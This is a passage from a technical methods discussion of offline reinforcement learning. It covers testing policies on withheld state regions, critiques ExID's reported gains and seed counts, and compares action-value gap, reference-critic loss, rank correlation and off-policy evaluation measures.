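Deleting only positions between −0.6 and −0.4 would be a cleaner test. Every episode would still start in the gap, but the data would still cover the flag and both slopes. The simulator's equations imply that a car starting near the valley floor must turn round on the right-hand slope at least once before reaching the flag. The recordings would therefore include slow states to the right of −0.4, where the tree recommends pushing left, and ExID's rule penalty could raise the value of that action. This test would be easier in one respect because the critic could interpolate between data on both sides of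 the gap.

### Cutting and thinning the recordings

Many recordings enter the withheld region partway through. For mazes, *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes either deleting the whole recording or cutting it where it first enters the region and labeling the cut as a timeout.

If a tester labelled the crossing at −0.8 as the end of a Mountain Car episode, its target would be the final reward of −1, the same as for reaching the flag, and the critic would learn that the two outcomes are equally good. With a timeout label, the target uses the critic's estimate of the next state's value, which is the difficulty the test is supposed to create. Deleting the last transition doesn't avoid this estimate, because the transition before it then ends in a state with no data.

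Neither option works for the Mountain Car gap above −0.8, because every episode starts inside the gap and both options would leave an empty dataset. The tester has to delete individual transitions instead, which leaves disconnected fragments of episodes.

Testers often also remove some of the remaining data to imitate a small dataset. In the maze tests, the researchers deleted whole episodes at random until 7–10% of the original data remained, which kept each remaining episode intact. Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe their reduced Mountain Car expert data as the first 10% of the samples. Taking the first 10% is harmless if the expert's behaviour never changes, but if the data were recorded while a policy was still training, those samples would come from when it performed worst.

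Thinning and deletion can each lower the score, so a tester should train a policy on each of four datasets: the complete data, a thinned copy, a copy with the region deleted, and a copy with both changes. Gangopadhyay and colleagues made this comparison for CQL on Mountain Car. Thinning alone lowered the score only a little, deleting the region also lowered it, and doing both lowered it the most.

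The DOGE tests show that a small deletion can greatly lower scores. The two rectangles held only about a tenth of the data, and the researchers did no thinning, but CQL and IQL lost 84% to 100% of their scores across four datasets. DOGE, which lets the policy take unrecorded actions that lie close to the data, lost 48% to 60%.

Deleting transitions also breaks up recordings, which can itself harm the learned policy. *Augmenting Offline RL with Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) removed 60% of the data in one range of states from a dataset for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. The score of TD3+BC fell from 93.21 to 2.68, even though 40% of the data in that range remained. Some of this drop may come from transitions whose next states no longer had data of their own, which made their training targets guesses. Deleting the same number of transitions at random from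 the whole dataset would show how much.

### Starting episodes inside the region

A policy can score well by avoiding the withheld states, so some test episodes should start in them, as in the maze tests of *RAD*. In the Farama Foundation's Mountain Car simulator, the tester can change the range of starting positions, but the car always starts at rest. To start an episode with the car moving, the tester must set the state directly.

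The deleted recordings are a good source of starting states. They contain no impossible combinations of position and velocity, and they show how the expert did from the same point. Starting every policy from the same list of states also helps. Mountain Car has no randomness after the start, so the only luck left in the comparison comes from training. The tester should report results separately for episodes that start inside and outside the gap, because an average over both can hide a failure in either.

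### Which policies to compare

A good score in the gap has several possible explanations, and each comparison below tests one of them.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | Does learning add anything to the rules? |
| Learner alone, on the reduced data | How much does the gap cost without rules? |
| Learner with a hard switch to the rules in the gap | Is training with the rules better than just following them? |
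| Learner trained on the complete data | How much of the loss do the rules recover? |
| New method with its rules turned off | Does the gain come from the rules or from another change, such as dropout? |
| New method in a second gap that the rules don't cover | Does the gain depend on the rules' advice? |

Gangopadhyay and colleagues' main results include the rules alone, the hard switch and the complete data. All eight baseline algorithms use the hard switch. Switching to poor rules can lower a baseline's score, so the results can't show how well these algorithms would have done without it.

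The comparison with the rules turned off would be especially useful because the dropout in ExID's critic may explain part of its success. The researchers also deleted only states that the rules cover, so they did not test how ExID behaves in missing states that no rule covers.

### ExID's scores

The experiments cover five tasks: Mountain Car, cart-pole, Lunar Lander, a grid with moving balls and a grid with lava. The first three have three types of data. Expert data come from a well-trained policy, replay data from a policy that was still learning, and noisy data from a well-trained policy that explored at random 20% of the time. For the grids, the researchers report only replay data. They kept 10% of the samples, deleted those from a region of states, and trained each method with three random seeds.

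These are five of the eleven results, with the reported spreads:

| Task and data | Rules alone | CQL with switch | Best baseline with switch | ExID | CQL, complete data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, expert | −159.9 ± 52.3 | −167.5 ± 12.3 | −147.7 ± 21.5 | −125.5 ± 2.6 | −128.6 ± 10.9 |
| Cart-pole, expert | 57.0 ± 5.4 | 121.8 ± 14.0 | 225.8 ± 74.4 | 307.2 ± 137.7 | 364.1 ± 22.2 |
| Lunar Lander, replay | 52.5 ± 26.5 | 61.8 ± 45.6 | 136.6 ± 12.4 | 156.0 ± 56.7 | 187.7 ± 25.6 |
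| Grid with balls, replay | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.59 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.07 | 0.92 ± 0.10 |
| Grid with lava, replay | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.11 | 0.46 ± 0.13 | 0.53 ± 0.01 |

ExID has a higher average than the rules and every baseline in all eleven results. It often beats the rules by a wide margin, so the policy must be doing more than copying them. However, it scores about 32 points lower than CQL with complete data on the Lunar Lander replay data, and it also falls short on both grids.

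In five of the eleven results, ExID scores higher than CQL trained on the complete data. On noisy Lunar Lander data, for example, ExID scores 163.6 and CQL scores 111.0. CQL trained on the complete data is therefore a poor upper bound when the recordings contain many bad actions, and the expert's own score would be a better one.

### Recomputing the claimed gain

Gangopadhyay and colleagues write that ExID improves performance by at least 27% over existing algorithms when data are limited. The table below shows the gain in each case, recomputed as ExID's lead over the best baseline divided by the size of that baseline's score. BC is behaviour cloning, REM trains on random mixtures of several value estimates, and QRDQN predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average.

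| Task and data | Best baseline | ExID | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, expert | −147.7 (REM) | −125.5 | 15% |
| Mountain Car, replay | −136.3 (REM) | −105.8 | 22% |
| Mountain Car, noisy | −135.0 (REM) | −109.9 | 19% |
| Cart-pole, expert | 225.8 (BC) | 307.2 | 36% |
| Cart-pole, replay | 180.7 (REM) | 340.3 | 88% |
| Cart-pole, noisy | 161.0 (QRDQN) | 228.6 | 42% |
| Lunar Lander, expert | 65.4 (CQL) | 161.3 | 147% |
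| Lunar Lander, replay | 136.6 (BC) | 156.0 | 14% |
| Lunar Lander, noisy | 101.6 (BCQ) | 163.6 | 61% |
| Grid with balls, replay | 0.59 (BC) | 0.79 | 34% |
| Grid with lava, replay | 0.29 (BC) | 0.46 | 59% |

The gain averages about 49% across the eleven cases, which is consistent with the claim in the paper's abstract of an average increase of at least 27%. In four of the cases, the gain is below 27%.

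Percentage gains are a poor way to compare these tasks because they depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 200 to every Mountain Car score, so that a car that never reached the flag scored 0, would raise the gain on expert data from 15% to 42% without changing how the car drives.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also write that ExID does best on replay data, where more recorded states are available for the rule penalty. The gains on Mountain Car and cart-pole fit this claim, but on Lunar Lander, replay data gave the smallest gain of the three data types.

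### Were these the states they removed?

The Mountain Car scores are consistent with the removal condition as printed. If the data contain no position above −0.8, the hard switch leaves the rules in control almost all the time, so CQL with the switch should score about the same as the rules alone. The two scores are close, at −167.5 for CQL with the switch and −159.9 for the rules alone.

The condition does not fit the reason given for it, though. Gangopadhyay and colleagues say they chose conditions that keep some of the states matching the information in the tree. They call "position above −0.5" the tree's most informative test, yet removing everything above −0.8 removes every state that passes it. As noted earlier, their table also seems to contradict their claim about this test. ExID scored slightly better without the states above −0.5 than in the main experiment. One possible explanation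 is that somebody swapped the two position columns.

For cart-pole, the printed condition removes every state in which the cart's velocity is above −1.5. All four state variables start within 0.05 of zero, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, so the condition would remove every starting state and almost all states that occur in ordinary balancing. Under the simulator's equations, a cart at rest would need eight consecutive pushes to the left to reach −1.5. The pole would then lean about 10 degrees, close to the 12-degree limit at which the episode ends.

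The cart-pole scores don't fit such a gap. It would leave the rules in control of the cart almost all the time, so every baseline with the switch should score close to the rules' 57. On expert data the baselines range from 15 to 226, so the learned policies must have been in control much of the time. Perhaps the researchers removed velocities below −1.5 instead. That would delete very little, and the experiment would mostly test thinning. Under either reading, the cart-pole results are weak evidence about unseen states.

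The Lunar Lander condition makes more sense. It removes states in which the lander tilts more than about two degrees to one side (an angle below −0.04 radians). Upright states and those with the opposite tilt remain in the data, and a lander can easily drift into the missing ones.

### What three seeds can establish

A random seed determines a network's initial weights, among other things. Seeds matter more than usual in a withheld region because there are no data there to correct the network's initial outputs. With the complete data, DOGE averaged 80.6 over five seeds in one medium maze, with a spread of 6.5. After some of the data were deleted, the average fell to 33.2 and the spread rose to 27.3.

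If the spreads in ExID's results are standard deviations between seeds, a 95% confidence interval for an average over three seeds extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side. For ExID on cart-pole expert data, the interval runs from −35 to 649, which is wider than the possible range of scores, 0 to 500. Three runs scoring 466, 228 and 228 would have almost exactly the reported average and spread, so a single training run could easily produce a policy that balances the pole for less than half the time allowed.

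On Mountain Car expert data, ExID's lead over CQL with the switch is statistically significant (p < 0.05 in a test that allows unequal spreads), but its lead over REM, the best baseline, is not (p ≈ 0.2). If the reported spreads are right, roughly ten seeds per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size over REM. Detecting ExID's lead over behaviour cloning on Lunar Lander replay data would take about 70 seeds per method.

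ExID's lead in all eleven results is stronger evidence than its lead in any one of them. If ExID were no better than the baselines, it would be unlikely to come first every time. But the results aren't fully independent, because all eleven come from one implementation and only five sets of rules. Any advantage unrelated to the rules, such as better tuning, would also appear in all of them.

Spreads estimated from so few runs can also mislead. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. With three seeds, the 95% interval extended an average of 40% of the mean to each side, and the order of the methods was unclear. With five seeds, it extended 22%. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to agree. ExID's small spread on Mountain Car expert data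 (2.6) could also be due to chance.

These algorithms learned by acting in the simulator, so the exact percentages may not apply to fixed data. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, estimates that reliable confidence intervals for ranking algorithms would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation.

Even a narrow interval around the average would not describe the particular policy that somebody uses. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that such an interval measures certainty about the average, while individual agents trained by the same algorithm can behave very differently. It suggests tolerance intervals, which estimate a range that contains a given share of the agents. A hospital that deploys a single policy needs to know how badly that policy could perform.

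The tasks vary little, and running more seeds would not change that. The agent has two to four actions to choose from, and the researchers defined each gap with a single condition that they knew the rules covered. The results therefore can't show whether rules help when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a dose, when dozens of variables define the gap, or when whoever wrote the rules doesn't know where the gap is.

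### Choosing the settings

A weight of λ = 0.5 for the rule penalty generally worked well on Mountain Car, cart-pole and Lunar Lander, and higher or lower values could reduce the score. On the two grids, 0.1 worked better. Gangopadhyay and colleagues think the right weight depends on the quality of the rules, and suggest 1 for perfect rules.

The scale of the rewards may also matter. When a rule contradicts a consistent expert, the balance g = αp/2λ from the earlier analysis leaves the expert's action ahead by about 0.05 if λ is 0.5, and by about 0.2 if λ is 0.1. If returns never exceed 1, as on the grids, ordinary estimation error can easily erase a lead of 0.05. It therefore makes sense to try a lower λ first, or to rescale the rewards, when applying ExID to a task with small rewards.

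The teacher network stayed fixed during the warm start, which lasted 30 episodes in all the main experiments. Without a warm start, the final policy was worse, probably because the critic began to revise the teacher before learning enough from either the teacher or the data. Longer warm starts improved the policy's early performance. After the warm start, the program checked every 15 episodes whether to revise the teacher.

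On cart-pole, Gangopadhyay and colleagues also tried switching off parts of the method after the warm start. Leaving the teacher unrevised made the policy worse. Dropping the rule penalty did too, so the rules still help after the warm start. The sensible default is to keep the penalty and use the critic to revise the teacher.

The researchers judged these settings by running the policies in the simulator, an advantage a real user wouldn't have. They also varied the teacher's learning rate by task, with a 1,000-fold difference between Mountain Car and cart-pole. The baselines' settings came from earlier work, so some of ExID's lead may come from tuning.

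Someone with only a fixed dataset could choose λ with a smaller version of the withheld-region test. They would withhold a second region from their recordings, train a policy with each of several values of λ, and keep the value whose policy most often matches the expert's recorded actions in that region. This needs no simulator, but it measures agreement with the expert rather than return. It also assumes the rules are about as good in the real gap as in the artificial one.

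The last experiment varied the rules themselves. Gangopadhyay and colleagues trained ExID on Lunar Lander expert data with five sets of rules:

| Rules | Result |
|---|---|
| Optimal | About the same as with the rules from the main experiment |
| Main experiment, averaging 52.5 alone | About the same as with optimal rules |
| Highly variable results | Slightly better than plain CQL, but also highly variable |
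| Lower average reward | Better than plain CQL on average, but slower to learn |
| Very bad actions | Worse than plain CQL |

Mediocre rules can therefore be enough, which helps when they have to come from a busy specialist. Gangopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to the revision of the teacher, but revision didn't make up for the worst rules. Before training, a tester with a simulator should therefore run the rules alone, starting some runs in the withheld states, and discard any set of rules that does worse there than plain CQL.

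## Measuring how far learned action values diverge from the expert's

A return measures how well a policy does in the withheld region, but we can't tell from the return in which states the policy chooses badly, or whether the critic's values are the cause. In the withheld Mountain Car states, Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore also compared the critic's value for the expert's action with its value for the learned policy's action.

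### The action-value gap

The difference between these two values is the action-value gap:

gap(s) = Q(s, a_expert) − Q(s, a_policy)

Measuring it takes four steps:

1. From the full dataset, take the expert's states and actions in the withheld region.
2. In each of these states, find the action that the learned policy would take.
3. Query the trained critic for the values of both actions, and subtract.
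4. Report the distribution of the gaps as well as their mean.

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest value, so its gap can't be positive. The gap is zero if the policy takes the expert's action or if the two actions tie, and negative otherwise. (If the critic uses dropout, the tester has to switch it off first, because random noise could otherwise produce a positive gap.)

If the policy network is separate from the critic, the gap can be positive, meaning that the critic rates the expert's action above the one the network chose. The fault then lies in the network. A negative gap suggests that the critic's values are at fault. The sign therefore helps to decide which of the two to correct, which the error measurements by Park and colleagues did not settle.

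Gangopadhyay and colleagues plotted the gap for CQL and ExID on the reduced expert, replay and noisy data. They took the expert's actions from the full expert dataset, at positions above −0.8. CQL's gap grew large, while ExID's stayed near zero. The plots for the replay and noisy data use a logarithmic scale, which can't show negative numbers, so they presumably show the gap's absolute value. Gangopadhyay and colleagues take the plots as evidence that ExID generalises to missing states that the rules cover.

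### What a small gap can hide

Both values in the gap come from the learner's critic, which was trained without data from these states. The gap therefore measures how far the critic's values diverge from the expert's choices, not how much harm the divergence does. A critic that valued every action in the valley at −100 would have a gap of zero in every withheld state but would give the policy no guidance.

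The gap also depends on the scale of the values. Doubling every reward doubles every gap and leaves the greedy policy unchanged. This matters when comparing CQL with ExID, because ExID's rule penalty can keep the differences between action values small. If both critics gave the same wrong action the highest value in the valley, CQL's gap would probably be larger.

A more serious problem is that ExID trains on nearly the same quantity. Its rule penalty would equal the gap squared if it used the expert's action instead of the teacher's. In the earlier example, where the penalty acted alone, ten training steps shrank the difference between the two values from 0.8 to about 0.09. That would count as a reduction of almost 90% in the gap, even though the greedy action was still wrong.

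ExID applies the penalty only in recorded states, so a small gap in the withheld states shows that something learned in the recorded states carried over to them. This may be the expert's preferences or only a tendency to give all actions similar values. ExID's higher returns are much better evidence that its policy improved, since the penalty doesn't act directly on returns.

### A larger gap that costs less

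The table below shows three invented states in which the true optimal values are known. The true loss is the true value of the expert's action minus the true value of the chosen action.

| State | Learned value, expert's action | Learned value, chosen action | Gap | True value, expert's action | True value, chosen action | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | −22 | −8 | −25 | −61 | 36 |
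| B | −28 | −28 | 0 | −24 | −24 | 0 |
| C | −35 | −20 | −15 | −24 | −25 | 1 |

With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a value of −25 means the car is about 29 steps from the flag, and −61 means it is about 94 steps away. The wrong push in state A therefore adds about 65 steps, which could happen if the car narrowly misses the flag and has to swing across the valley and back. In state C, the critic's disagreement with the expert is almost twice as large, but the mistake adds only a step or so.

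Suppose a tester is comparing two new methods. One corrects the choice in state C, which moves the mean gap from −7.7 to −2.7 and the mean loss from 12.3 to 12. The other corrects the choice in state A, which moves the mean gap only to −5 but cuts the mean loss to 0.3. A tester who went by the mean gap would choose the first method, even though the second removes nearly all the loss.

### Measures to put beside the gap

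In the formulas below, sᵢ is a withheld state, aᵢ is the expert's action there and π(sᵢ) is the policy's action. Each mean is over the states tested.

| Measure | Formula | What it needs | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | share of states with π(sᵢ) = aᵢ | The expert's actions | A rare mistake is very costly, or several actions are equally good |
| Squared action error | mean of ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² | The expert's actions, as continuous numbers | Good actions lie far apart |
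| Scaled gap | mean gap ÷ standard deviation of maxₐ Q(sᵢ,a) | The expert's actions and the critic | The critic's values are nearly constant |
| Loss under a reference critic | mean of maxₐ Q_ref(sᵢ,a) − Q_ref(sᵢ,π(sᵢ)) | A critic trained on the full data or in simulation | The reference critic had no data on the policy's actions |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (m(m² − 1)) | Reference values for m actions in each state | The errors are among actions that nobody would take |
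| Return from inside the region | mean of Σₜ γᵗrₜ₊₁ over the starts | A simulator | The average hides a few total failures |

Zhang and colleagues scored DKQ by its agreement with Ancestry's users, and the same score can be computed with an expert in their place. Agreement does not depend on the scale of the values, but it gives the mistakes in states A and C equal weight.

Scaling the gap removes the effect of the reward units, so two critics are easier to compare. It can't correct the ordering of the states, because it divides every gap by the same number. The chosen actions in the three states have learned values of −22, −28 and −20, with a standard deviation of 3.4, so the scaled gaps are −2.4, 0 and −4.4, and state C still looks the worst.

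### Action errors in the expert's states

Squared action error suits continuous actions such as steering angles and joint torques. It makes little sense for Mountain Car's three discrete actions, because the result would depend on how they are numbered.

*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* treats its slightly lower errors, mentioned earlier, as a sign that its method handles unseen states better than the older one, Diffusion Q-Learning. The differences in error don't match those in performance. The scores here are on a scale where 100 is an expert:

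| Training data for HalfCheetah | Error, new method | Error, older method | Score, new method | Score, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 0.458 | 0.462 | 63.8 | 51.1 |
| Replay of that policy's training | 0.560 | 0.582 | 51.2 | 47.8 |

On the first dataset, the error was 1% lower and the score was 25% higher. On the second, the error was 4% lower, but the score was only 7% higher. The paper also cites the higher scores as a sign of robustness in unseen states, but a policy could score higher by acting better in familiar ones.

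Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022) reported similar results earlier in *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, which compared policies from five algorithms on nine datasets from simulated robots. The policies with the best returns usually had action errors as large as the others' or larger. On one HalfCheetah dataset, all five errors lay between 8.27 and 8.45. Park and colleagues, who found that evaluation error did track performance, point out that these locomotion tasks are relatively simple. They also measured error in the states that the learned policy visits, not those the expert visits.

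The choice of states also matters in Mountain Car. An expert crosses the valley floor in a few steps, so its recordings contain few slow states there, but a stalled car spends the whole episode in them. Measuring errors in those states requires an expert that can choose actions in new states, such as a controller or a trained agent, because the recordings don't show what the expert would have done.

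### Losses under reference values

A reference critic replaces the learner's estimates of its own action values with estimates based on better information. In Mountain Car, a tester can get almost exact values by dividing the two state variables into a fine grid and repeating the Bellman update in every cell until the values stop changing. Alternatively, the tester can set the simulator to a withheld state, take the action being evaluated, let the expert drive from there and add up the rewards. One run per action is enough because nothing after the start is random. The total is the optimal value only if the expert drives optimally.

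Training the reference critic on the full dataset is easier, but the critic can be unreliable if that dataset contains only expert driving. It then has data in every relevant state but none on the actions the expert avoided, which are the ones the tester wants to evaluate. If the tester uses CQL, its penalty will also push those actions' values down, making every disagreement with the expert look like a large loss in value. Replay or noisy data would produce a better reference critic.

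Under the true values, the losses in the three example states are 36, 0 and 1. Averaged over the expert's states, such losses show where the policy's choices would lower the return. By the performance difference identity, the losses add up to the lost return only when the tester discounts them suitably and takes them from the states that the policy itself visits.

### Ranking the actions

A critic can rank actions correctly even if every value it assigns them is wrong. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. In the formula above, d is the difference between an action's rank under the learned critic and its rank under the reference. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

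With three actions, swapping either the best two or the worst two gives 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 24 = 0.5, but only swapping the best two changes which action a greedy policy picks.

Fu and colleagues calculated this correlation for four algorithms, including CQL and IQL, on the same nine datasets. They took the reference ranking from an agent trained in the simulator. The candidate actions in each state were those the four learned policies proposed, with some random noise added. All 36 correlations were between −0.06 and 0.16, so the critics were hardly better than chance at ordering these actions. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the best-performing algorithm, COMBO, had a correlation of 0.01, against 0.13 for TD3+BC.

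This result is less strange than it sounds, because a policy needs only one good action in each state and doesn't have to rank the others correctly. Errors in the reference may also explain part of the result. An agent trained by practice learns mostly from its own actions, so its critic could easily misjudge the actions other policies propose.

A second test in the same study is more useful for someone deploying a policy. Fu and colleagues counted how often each algorithm's action was the best or the worst among the five policies' choices. On that HalfCheetah dataset, COMBO's action was the best in 41% of states and the worst in 33%, a pattern that an average over states would hide. Bad actions do little harm in HalfCheetah, but they can make the two-legged walker fall, which ends the episode. Fu and colleagues attribute COMBO's lower scores on the walker to this difference.

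*RankQ* (2026) avoids the reference critic. It makes worse versions of successful actions and checks how often a critic values the original more highly. In a cube-stacking task, CQL did well when comparing successful actions with random or very noisy ones. It did less well with slightly noisy or permuted actions, although it improved on the slightly noisy ones during training. RankQ's own critic was the most accurate on every type, but its training loss enforces these orderings, so the comparison has the same weakness as ExID's small gap. The check also needs successful actions, which a real gap in the data doesn't contain.

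### Estimating returns without a simulator

A hospital with a real gap in its records has neither expert actions nor a simulator for the missing states. Off-policy evaluation is the standard way to judge a policy from recorded data alone. It estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy collected. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the main approaches and their weaknesses in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*.

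Importance sampling reweights the recorded episodes. If μ is the policy that produced the data, each episode gets the weight

w = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)

Episodes that the new policy would be more likely to produce count for more. The estimate is correct on average if the data cover everything the policy does, but its variance grows exponentially with episode length. If the recorded policy takes the new policy's action 80% of the time at each step, only about one episode in 70,000 still matches after 50 steps, and it gets a weight of about 70,000. If no recorded episode enters the missing region, no choice of weights can show what would happen there.

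Fitted Q-evaluation trains a new critic for the policy under test, with the target r + γQ(s′,π(s′)). It avoids the exponential variance but has its own settings, which there is no obvious way to choose. Liu and colleagues found in preliminary work that fitted Q-evaluation often diverges when the policy comes from CQL. A third approach learns a model of the environment and runs the policy in it. Both the new critic and the learned model extrapolate in regions the data do not cover, as the original critic did.

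A separate critic is still better than the learner's own. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested how well estimated returns rank trained policies.

In this 2020 paper, estimates from a separately fitted critic ranked the policies better than the learners' own values did. The estimates were most reliable for policies that stay close to the data. Their rank correlation with actual returns was above 0.9 on most tasks for algorithms that keep the policy near the recorded actions, but quite low on the hardest locomotion tasks for an algorithm without that constraint.

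### Why coverage decides the matter

A better estimator can't remove this limit. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, cites a proof that without some assumption about coverage, even strong assumptions about the critic can't guarantee learning from a reasonable number of samples. The concentrability coefficient is infinite for the reduced Mountain Car data, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* concludes that improvement is impossible in that case without further assumptions. A human-written rule is one such assumption, but a tester can't use a rule to check whether that same rule is correct.

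Theorists also measure coverage in terms of the critic's features, which is less strict than counting states. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) defines

C(π,μ) = E_π[ φᵀ A⁻¹ φ ]

where φ is the feature vector of a state and action, A is the average of φφᵀ over the data, and the outer average is over the pairs that the tested policy visits. With a single feature whose average square is 0.04 in the data and 1 under the policy, C is 25. If the policy needs a feature that is always zero in the data, C is infinite. An unseen state can have a low score if its features resemble recorded ones, but that helps only if the true values depend on those features in the same way there. Computing C also requires knowing where the policy goes.

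Theorists have not settled on one definition of coverage, even for critics that are linear in their features. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and Huang (2026) propose a definition that accounts for how the features change from one step to the next, and show that it matches several earlier definitions under those definitions' own assumptions.

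A more modest aim is to report a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) assumes that outcomes change smoothly and derives upper and lower limits on the value of actions that the recorded policy never takes. The same idea could apply to states. If values change by at most 50 per unit of distance, and the nearest recorded state is 0.3 away and worth −20, the unseen state is worth between −35 and −5. The range is valid only if the smoothness assumption holds. In Mountain Car, two cars at almost the same speed can have very different values if one reaches the flag and the other needs another swing across the valley.

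### Asking critics and specialists

The ensemble check described earlier can at least flag doubtful states. Comparing the critics' greedy actions is more informative than comparing their values, because critics with different values can still have the same greedy action. If the greedy action is to push right for three of five critics and to push left for the other two, the disagreement is 40%.

People can supply information the data lack. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) supplements the weighted recordings with specialists' estimates of what would have happened if a recorded episode had gone slightly differently. This improved the evaluation in toy problems and a simulator inspired by health care, even when some estimates were biased, noisy or missing. *CANDOR* (2024) combines such estimates with an estimator that uses both weights and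 a fitted model of the rewards.

Specialists' time is expensive, so Limaye (2025), in *APRIL*, used language models to do the annotation. The models predicted how a patient's clinical measurements would change under another treatment, and a known reward function converted the predictions into scores. The estimates improved significantly in most cases, up to a point. The setting has only one decision per patient, so it doesn't capture how errors build up over many steps.

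These annotations mostly describe untried actions in or near recorded states. For a region with no records, somebody has to construct plausible states first. A specialist can then judge how harmful the policy's action and one or two alternatives would be in each state, without knowing which action is the policy's. If the policy chooses no harmful action in 60 randomly drawn states, its true rate of harmful choices is probably below 5%. That may still be too high if each harmful choice could kill a patient. The reviewer should not be the person who wrote the rules, or the review will repeat the rules' mistakes.

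### Low Bellman error proves little

It is tempting to trust a critic that fits the Bellman equation closely on the recorded data. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of that equation:

error(s,a) = Q(s,a) − E[ r + γQ(s′,a′) ]

If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, the values are exactly right. Zero error on an incomplete dataset doesn't guarantee accurate values in either the missing states or the recorded ones. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves this and gives an example with two states. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, and the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.99, a critic that assigns 99 to the first state and 100 to the second has no Bellman error on the data, because 0.99 × 100 = 99.

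Errors in a critic's values can also cancel in the Bellman error even when no data are missing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that overestimates every value by 1 has a Bellman error of only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If its errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, its values are just as far from the truth, but the Bellman error is typically about 1.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. They compared a method that minimises the Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which only moves each value towards its target. These are the results for the noisiest data. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is a fraction of the average true value:

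| Robot | Bellman error, direct method | Value error, direct method | Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

The method with the much lower Bellman error had the less accurate values every time. Fujimoto and colleagues found, however, that Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated among critics from the same algorithm when the data came from the policy under test. That condition does not hold when the data have a gap.

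The Bellman error is hard to measure in a random environment. Suppose the next state is worth −10 or −30 with equal probability, and the critic correctly values the current state at −20.8. Its Bellman error is zero, but its value differs by 9.9 from the target computed from each recorded transition, so the average squared difference is 98. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing among several critics using an average of unsquared differences, in which the noise cancels out. Their method did well on Hopper, but its guarantee also depends on coverage. In the two-state example, it would give the correct critic and the wrong one the same perfect score.

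### What to report

With a simulator, the main result should be the return from starting states inside the withheld region, next to the expert's return from the same states. The tester should include the worst runs as well as the average. To explain that result, the tester should add:

- the loss under true or reference values, both in the expert's withheld states and in the states that the policy visits, with the largest losses listed separately;
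- the policy's agreement with the expert, or the squared action error if the actions are continuous;
- the distribution of the action-value gap, with and without scaling, to show where the critic disagrees with the expert.

A tester who has withheld recordings but no simulator can still report agreement, the gap, and the loss under a critic trained on the full data. The tester should also state which actions those data contain, because the critic's values for any other actions are guesses.

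For a real gap in the data with no expert recordings, the useful measures are disagreement between critics and blind review by a second specialist. Evaluators should report an off-policy estimate only with a measure of coverage. If the policy is likely to enter the gap, they should report its return there as unknown.
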